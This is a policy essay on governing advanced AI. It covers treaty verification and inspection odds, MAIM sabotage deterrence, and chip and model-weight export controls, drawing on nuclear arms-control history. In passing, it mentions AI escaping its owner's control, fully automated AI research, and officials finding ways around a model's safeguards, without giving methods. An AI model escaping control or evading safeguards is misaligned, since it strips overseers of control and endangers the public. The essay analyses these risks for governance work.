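Production is the strongest part of the comparison, and chips' short lives are an advantage that people often overlook. If a country cut off a cheat's supply of new chips, that country's position would improve each year as the cheat's existing chips aged, whereas a hidden stock of plutonium stays dangerous indefinitely.

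The most serious difference between AI models and plutonium is that models can be copied. If plutonium is stolen from a store, the store is short by that amount, and police may recover it. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Copying also limits what inspectors gain by discovering a forbidden training run late. As Daley points out, if someone has already trained and copied the model, inspectors learn that the run happened but get no advance warning.

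### Would inspectors find out in time?

Suppose inspectors check a country once a year, and each check finds an existing violation with probability p. If a cheating country needs T years to break out, the chance of detecting the violation before then is 1 − (1 − p)^T when T is a whole number. When T is less than one, there may be no check before the breakout, so the chance is p × T. The IAEA has used 20% as its standard for a low probability of detection and 90% for a high one.

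| Time needed to break out | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 13% | 23% |
| 1 year | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 years | 36% | 75% | 99% |
| 5 years | 67% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Even mediocre yearly inspections are good enough to catch a slow cheat, but a fast one will usually escape them, however thorough they are. Better algorithms gradually make cheating faster. Sixteen H100s would need five years to train a model with 10^24 operations, so inspectors with a 50% chance of detecting the cheat at each yearly visit would have a 97% chance of catching it before it finished. After two years of algorithmic progress at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in six or seven months, and the inspectors' chance would fall to about 27%. They would have to come every five or six weeks to restore it to 97%.

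These figures assume that each check has an independent chance of success, but a well-hidden site may defeat every inspection for the same reason. Suppose half of all cheats choose a hiding place that inspectors find on the first visit, and the rest choose one they never find. The first check would still catch 50% of the cheats, but repeating it for five years would catch no more. Adding methods that fail for different reasons, such as electricity records and whistleblowers, therefore helps more than repeating the same inspection. Detection must also come early enough for other countries to respond, so a check in the last weeks before breakout may be useless.

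### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground tests because, after years of bargaining, the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about inspections. American negotiators had once wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. By early 1963 they had come down to seven, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that more than three would allow spying.

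Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. The governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside the others' territory. Radioactive fallout declined, but both superpowers later conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty.

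The United States and China might reach a similar bargain on AI, limiting very large training runs at known sites, which they can verify fairly well, and leaving out research and small clusters. Such a treaty could be worth having, as the 1963 treaty was, but it would give companies a strong reason to move their efforts into whatever it left out.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns against confusing two kinds of verification when drawing on nuclear history. The IAEA checks civilian programmes within countries, while arms-control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping to agreed limits. Keeping a register of data centres in dozens of countries would resemble the IAEA's work. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be more like the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which American inspectors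 were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements like this, which experts on both sides can repeat. No instrument can measure whether an AI system is dangerous, so the MIRI draft relies on counting arithmetic operations instead.

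A treaty must then define what counts towards its limits. Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". New START, for example, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, because that was easy to check. An AI treaty would need similar rules on whether further training of an old model counts as a new run, and whether running a model to produce training data counts towards the limit.

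Daley expects arguments over such rules to escalate. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, so its rival grows doubtful and demands more access. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, a series of reports on how many chips are in use might reveal when a company plans to finish its next model. Domestic opponents can also present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that no agreement can work. Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued this way about muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but difficult.

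Daley concludes that no inspector can prove that cheating isn't happening somewhere. Daley wants each country to be able to see exactly what information inspectors collect, and wants experts to measure how well proposed methods work before politicians argue about them. The United States and China could begin by agreeing to declare large training runs in advance, which would reduce surprises without limiting either country.

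Panda and McKeon also advise against designing verification around the worst case. American officials adopted a more practical standard for the INF Treaty. Paul Nitze, one of President Reagan's senior arms-control advisers, said that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads.

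This standard suits a slow takeoff, in which a secret project might gain a few months' lead that others could make up. In a fast takeoff, one hidden project could be decisive, so advising a government to ignore the worst case is much harder. Panda and McKeon's advice is therefore best for agreements made early, when there would still be time to respond to a violation.

### What could start now

The tools for checking what chips compute are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, infers that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make a pause much cheaper. The field is growing but still small. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), held in May, just over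 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods including cryptographic proofs, repeated calculations and physical sensors.

Nuclear scientists also began technical work before their governments had agreed on a treaty. An international group of experts spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and Daley warns that there will not be so much time for AI. A shorter joint effort may be a better model. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States later accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Many seismologists thought this was wrong, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada and made Soviet explosions look larger.

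In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on better verification rules, and the treaty finally took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try out sensors and audits on a small data centre in each country, using a model that neither needs to keep secret.

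## Could the threat of sabotage deter a race?

Inspections need the host country's consent, and Washington and Beijing may never give it. A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to wreck it instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call deterrence based on this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive.

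They expect MAIM to arise without a treaty. If a country close to superintelligence lost control of it, its rivals might not survive, and if it kept control, they would be at its mercy. The rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that powerful states have the means to do so. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

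The threatened attacks escalate in steps. A state might begin by secretly degrading a training run, go on to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild attack gives the other country a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether anything stronger is needed.

Without some agreed rules, the threat of sabotage could lead to panic, so the proposal includes measures to prevent that. Governments would say which AI projects they considered intolerable, keep talking as the technology changed, and accept inspections. They would also avoid hardening their data centres against attack, much as the ABM Treaty kept each superpower exposed to the other's missiles.

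### Retaliation and prevention

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two countries could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise nuclear attack, so neither can gain by striking first. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said that the American forces that survived a Soviet attack should still be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

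Submarines at sea are the best example of such forces, because an attacker can't find them all at once. Since they will survive an attack, they also let a government wait and see whether a warning is real. Warnings can be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) work and check whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has each one.

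| Feature | Nuclear retaliation (MAD) | Sabotage of AI (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missile attack | Gradual progress in AI research |
| Visibility | Sensors detect missiles in flight | A project may be hidden, and its power is hard to judge |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Survival | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Advanced AI might disable the rival's ability to respond |
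| Effect | Near-certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI may escape its owner's control |
| Shared understanding | Both governments know the rules | Few governments have accepted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this applies the wrong standard. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it stops a rival's project before it succeeds. Deterrence theorists call the first punishment and the second denial. Denial does not require the victim to know who was responsible, because a project that will probably fail is a bad investment no matter who sabotages it.

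That is a fair answer about attribution, but it conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal to use the first, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can't do this reliably, since the victim may mistake it for a crime or a technical fault, or blame the wrong country. To make the warning clear, the attacker has to admit responsibility and risk retaliation.

The row on survival shows a more damaging difference. Waiting is fairly safe under MAD, but under MAIM a country that waits too long may find that its rival's AI can block any attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM needs both sides to be ready to strike first.

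### When does racing pay?

Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence gains a country G, compared with holding back. A sabotaged bid costs it C, and sabotage succeeds with probability q. On average, racing pays when

(1 − q)G > qC.

This is equivalent to q being below G/(G + C). If G is 100 and C is 50, the threshold is 100/150, so the threat deters a race only if sabotage has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding.

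Reaching 67% is hard because the rival must notice the project in time, decide to attack it, and do enough damage to stop it. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, q is only 51%, and racing is the better choice. If the steps were equally likely, each would have to be above about 87%. A country that hid its project well enough to cut the chance of discovery to 50% would not be deterred, even if the other two steps were certain. Barnett and Scher therefore think the regime can be stable only if each country can see and sabotage the other's work well enough, though they note that governments could improve both abilities.

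Whether the threat deters a country depends on the country's own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Suppose the true figure is 80%, so racing loses 20 on average, but the country's leaders believe it is 50% and expect to gain 25. They race, and their rival probably sabotages them. Nuclear powers prevent rivals from making this mistake by testing missiles and parading them in public. But a state that revealed how it could break into a rival's data centres would help the rival keep it out, so the weapons on MAIM's lower rungs are hard to advertise.

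Uncertainty can also favour deterrence. On the figures above, a gambler who cared only about the average outcome would race at a q of 60%, but a cautious government might not accept a 60% chance of losing an enormous investment and starting a confrontation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, accepts this point but warns that fear or ambition could push leaders towards racing.

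Abecassis's main doubt is whether sabotage can stop a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something spoils it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If a project can make three attempts and each has an 80% chance of failing through sabotage, the chance that all three fail is only 51%. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but never stopped them.

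### The jackpot problem

The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to C. The table shows what happens when the prize is very large or the penalty is small.

| Prize (G) | Cost of a sabotaged bid (C) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 67% |

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in March 2025 that the penalty for defying the threat would be small. A country would lose its AI programme whether it obeyed the threat or defied it and was attacked, so it might as well try. This slightly understates the penalty, because an attack could also destroy data centres that the country uses for ordinary AI, but C may well be closer to 5 than to 50.

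Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to attack rivals' AI projects because superintelligence might let its owner dominate everyone else. But if superintelligence is worth that much, a moderate risk of sabotage will not deter a state from building it. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to extend to targets beyond AI, which would increase the threatened harm but turn a fairly limited form of deterrence into a much more dangerous one.

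Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would persist if it expected such a strong response. They are right that MAIM would still be useful, but it would then be slowing a race that deterrence had failed to prevent. Time gained by sabotage is also less useful than time gained by agreement, because developers under attack have reasons to hide their work, cut testing short and keep outside evaluators away.

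A country that fears losing control of its AI expects to gain less from racing, just as it would from cheating on a treaty. Suppose success is worth 100, but there is a 10% chance that the AI escapes control and causes a loss of 500. G is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, and the threshold falls from 67% to 44%. If the chance of escape is 20%, G is negative and no threat of sabotage is needed to deter the country from racing.

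### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

The size of G depends heavily on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it could not. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, and the attack would involve thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. If each of 200 launchers had an independent 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be only 13%.

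The defender could also respond by disconnecting more of its command systems from outside networks, building decoys, or even moving missile submarines into large lakes such as Baikal, where enemy vessels can't hunt them. A perfect missile shield would do little against a bomb in an underwater drone near a port. The Modern War Institute adds that AI helps those who hide as well as those who search, for instance by running underwater vehicles that imitate a submarine.

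Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, and it implies that China, Russia or the United States might survive losing the race. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence that nobody controls, which might not care about retaliation. Leaders would also have to believe the argument for it to prevent an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government may attack because it expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon, even if that expectation is wrong.

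MAIM can therefore work only in a narrow range of cases. If leaders agree with Fearon, they won't think superintelligence is worth a war, and threats to start one over it will be hard to believe. If they expect the winner to rule the world, the threats become believable, but winning may seem worth the risk. Deterrence is most likely to hold if governments fear being dominated more than they want to dominate. That is plausible for the United States. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a settlement in which both countries remained great powers would meet most American aims, and that the public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy.

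### Where is the line?

Even a willing attacker needs to know when to attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr saw no obvious threshold in AI development, and thought intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each country would watch the other with growing suspicion, and Mazarr quotes a passage warning that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

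A cautious country could also advance in steps too small to provoke an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. For example, it could give its AI agents slightly more of the research each month. No single step would seem worth a war, but together the steps might lead to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. They add that a threat can work without a precise boundary. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

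The comparison with the power grid supports their argument less than they suggest. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only doubt is how severe an attack must be to bring a nuclear response. In AI research, the event that would trigger a response is hard to detect. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, and would also have to work out whether people were still directing the research.

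The line may also come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. In the doubling model with r = 2, the early doublings take far longer than the later ones, so a rival would have to act during the early ones, when the evidence is weakest. Abecassis therefore favours earlier lines that outsiders can see more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines, but a country would first have to accept the inspections, either willingly or under threat.

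Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, could be more dangerous than its arrival. Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness probably matters more than speed, because inspections would show each country how close the other was to AGI even during a slowdown. Without inspections, a slowdown would prolong the uncertainty.

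### How sabotage could lead to war

A country considering sabotage also has to think about how the target might respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative.

Suppose China sees a 50% chance that American superintelligence would dominate it, and counts that as a loss of 100. If sabotage would prevent this 60% of the time, it reduces China's expected loss by 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. If a war would be a loss of 500, sabotage is worthwhile only when it has less than a 6% chance of starting one. A quiet cyberattack might fall below that threshold, but a missile attack on American soil almost certainly would not. The attacks China could credibly threaten are therefore the ones least likely to stop a well-protected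 project.

China may also have little reason to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies reach AGI first and then copy their work, in which case spying would be more useful to it than sabotage. Russia has a weaker AI industry and less hope of catching up, so it may have more reason to attack. Threatening to retaliate against Russian AI projects would not deter it much, because it has less to lose.

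Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In similar cases, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The attacks also did not always end the danger, since Iraq responded to the 1981 raid with a larger, secret programme.

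The record is more discouraging where the target was a major power. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered a similar attack in 1969, after China had the bomb. Both governments feared what China might do with nuclear weapons, but they decided against attacking because neither thought stopping the program was worth a war. Superintelligence might frighten leaders more than a Chinese bomb did, but they would now be considering an attack on a country that could destroy their own.

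Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates a risk of war, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They think agreed warnings and inspections would reduce that risk. They are right that the motive for sabotage would exist anyway. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended that American officials rehearse when and how they might act to keep China from reaching AGI. If governments are already considering such attacks, it is better for them to discuss limits in advance.

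But warnings make a war less likely only if the other country understands and believes them. Wildeford and Delaney note that American leaders might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff, or feel unable to give in to blackmail. The United States could also reject MAIM, harden its data centres and promise massive retaliation for any attack. If two governments adopted that policy while threatening each other's projects, they would be in greater danger than if neither had made threats.

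*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race mathematically. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. In this version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. However, shared dangers such as misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

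With MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will make countries hold back, so that the worst attacks never happen. In Root's simplest game, however, the sabotage does happen, as it did in the war games Abecassis describes. A constant exchange of low-level attacks may be more realistic than restraint, and could slow AI somewhat without making anyone safer from a sudden escalation.

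Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that threats or attacks would slow AI by at least six months. This is the product of three personal judgements: a chance of about 70% that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that China will then act forcefully enough, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Even such a slowdown would not guarantee lasting peace, because a country might later resume its project in secret.

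### Hide the data centres or leave them exposed?

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, stay near the frontier and make its society and AI industry harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI industry more resilient.

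Resilience supplies the part of MAD that MAIM leaves out, the ability to absorb an attack. A country with that ability has less reason to panic, and its rival has less to gain by striking first. But resilience also lowers q. A country with a well-protected project can race towards superintelligence with less fear of sabotage, so a policy that guards against war also removes a possible deterrent to racing.

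Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to develop in many small steps and to be strong in some fields long before others, so nobody would get a sudden chance to dominate. The acceleration of 2026 makes that assumption less safe. If AI improves gradually, resilience is the better policy because there would be time to respond without resorting to bombing, but in a fast takeoff, resilience would protect whichever project was about to become most dangerous.

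Nearly the opposite would suit MAIM. Delaney suggests that people who prefer it should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let a rival see what a project was doing and disable it without missiles. It would also make the model weights easier to steal, and the thief might be a criminal group instead of a government.

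## Can controls on chips and model weights keep advanced AI in few hands?

Poorly protected data centres might suit MAIM, but they would undermine another part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. This is a form of non-proliferation, which means limiting how many governments, companies and people can build or run the most capable AI. A government can try to do this by controlling the chips, the machines that make chips, or the finished model weights.

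### Chips and chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the limits a year later because NVIDIA had designed chips that fell just below them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

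American policy on exporting finished chips has changed repeatedly. The government stopped sales of the H20, a weakened NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 it began considering case by case whether to license the more powerful H200, while still barring NVIDIA's newest chips. Controls on chipmaking machines probably matter more in the long run, because a country that can make its own advanced chips doesn't need to import them.

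Once a chip has left the country, the seller may know little about where it is beyond what the buyer says. A trusted server could help check its location by sending it a question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is not in Shanghai. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. But the checks would not reveal who is using a chip, and Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centres.

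### Model weights

To protect weights from theft, a company can keep few copies, give few employees access to them and limit how fast data leaves its network. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in 43 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second would increase the copying time to three days and give staff more time to notice the theft.

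In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five levels of security for model weights. The first keeps out amateurs, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. California requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the European Union requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Both laws leave companies a lot of room to decide how much protection is enough.

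A company can also publish its weights, and American law does not forbid this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies were due to comply.

The government can still restrict access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after their release. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding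 to their concerns. The department lifted the block on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Nobody could do the same to GLM-5.3, because its weights are public. In August its developer, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), judged the model so good at hacking that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model.

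### How suppliers limited the spread of the bomb

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare AI chips with uranium enrichment and reprocessing, since few countries could enrich or reprocess on an industrial scale. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share, typically with centrifuges. Reprocessing, the other route to a bomb, extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

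The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is also less clear than they argue. France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Most of the enrichment work needed for bomb-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium is ready for a reactor. Suppliers therefore had to restrict the technology itself and could not rely on promises about its use.

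They learned this from India, which in 1974 exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began the talks that created the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to require safeguards on their exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. American pressure also led France to drop plans to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

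Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has sought nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel in return for agreeing not to enrich uranium. The AI equivalent is a hosted model, which customers can use without holding the weights. But this bargain depends on a reliable supplier. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, and in 1975 Brazil arranged to buy enrichment technology from West Germany. The sudden block on Claude in June 2026 gave foreign customers a similar reason to want their own weights.

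The worst leak of nuclear technology began in 1975, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and took them home. Pakistan bought parts from European companies and built a bomb. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, until the United States and its allies intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also made an exception to its own rules, exempting India from its restrictions in 2008 even though India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Kreps et al.).

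Even so, stolen designs were only a start. Pakistan needed years to use them to produce bomb material, and Libya never managed it, because centrifuges require special materials and skilled engineers. Stealing model weights is closer to stealing a bomb than its blueprint, because the thief gets a finished product that can run the same day and be copied.

### How much AI controls have leaked

Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In one place and running at 40% of capacity, 140,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about fifteen hours, but smuggled chips end up scattered among many buyers. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so the controls may have limited how many chips China has,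 even though they did not stop the smuggling.

By Parrack's figures, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, that disadvantage alone should put Chinese models about fourteen months behind, even if every new algorithm reached China immediately. The measured gap is smaller. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute put at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

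These figures may make open models look stronger than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the same problem. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but that the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test.

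Copying probably explains part of the small gap. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train on them, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Controls on chips and weights do not stop this, because AI companies sell those outputs. The White House said in April that such copies do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

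The House committee's report, released in November, also describes how widely American businesses use Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. GLM-5.2, for example, cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

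The chairmen say we can no longer assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Yet their main example, GLM-5.3, matched Claude Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced it. The lag has hardly changed, but a model that far behind can now build complete cyberattacks by itself.

The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is about dependence on China, and it leads the chairmen to recommend building American open-weight models. A bill to promote such models was advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American models would reduce dependence on China, but equally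 capable ones would be just as available to terrorists.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote the AI Frontiers article against the nuclear framework, describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think chips don't meet this condition, partly because China has a strong incentive to make its own. If open models that trail the frontier by a few months are good enough for most business, crime and military work, controlling the frontier will not prevent most of the uses that matter.

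The events of 2026 support those who doubt that controls can work for ordinary uses of AI, but some people still think chips are a constraint at the frontier. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to compete there (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can limit who trains the most advanced models, but think that stopping a finished model from spreading is nearly impossible. They would rather constrain behaviour. They propose a promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, similar to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal companies' secrets through cyberattacks. They also cite an American–Soviet agreement that required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres at sea as a precedent for advance notice of large training runs.

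Norms suit activities that states can observe and might want to stop. But by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge. Terrorists make no such promises, and a norm about how to use AI does not help if developers lose control of a system before anyone uses it.

### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe also think governments cannot control AI as a whole. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they instead propose an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a verifiable digital mark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and produce explanations of their decisions that people can audit. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the same standards.

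The precedent for these controls is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which started partly to keep commercial competition fair. Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would join a similar arrangement for AI for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year in sales. AI companies might similarly fear losing government customers.

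The standards would make it easier to tell what honest governments are doing, but a dishonest one could put an unmarked civilian model in a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel can work only if a secret advantage would be short-lived and limited, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Those conditions might fail in a fast takeoff, so the cartel is suited to managing the military use of widely available AI and offers little protection against a race to superintelligence.

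### Is delay enough?

Defenders of controls can answer most of these objections by aiming only to delay the spread of a capability, which gives others time to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls provide some time, and say the main question is how to use it.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, but a head start of several months on that many flaws is a real benefit.

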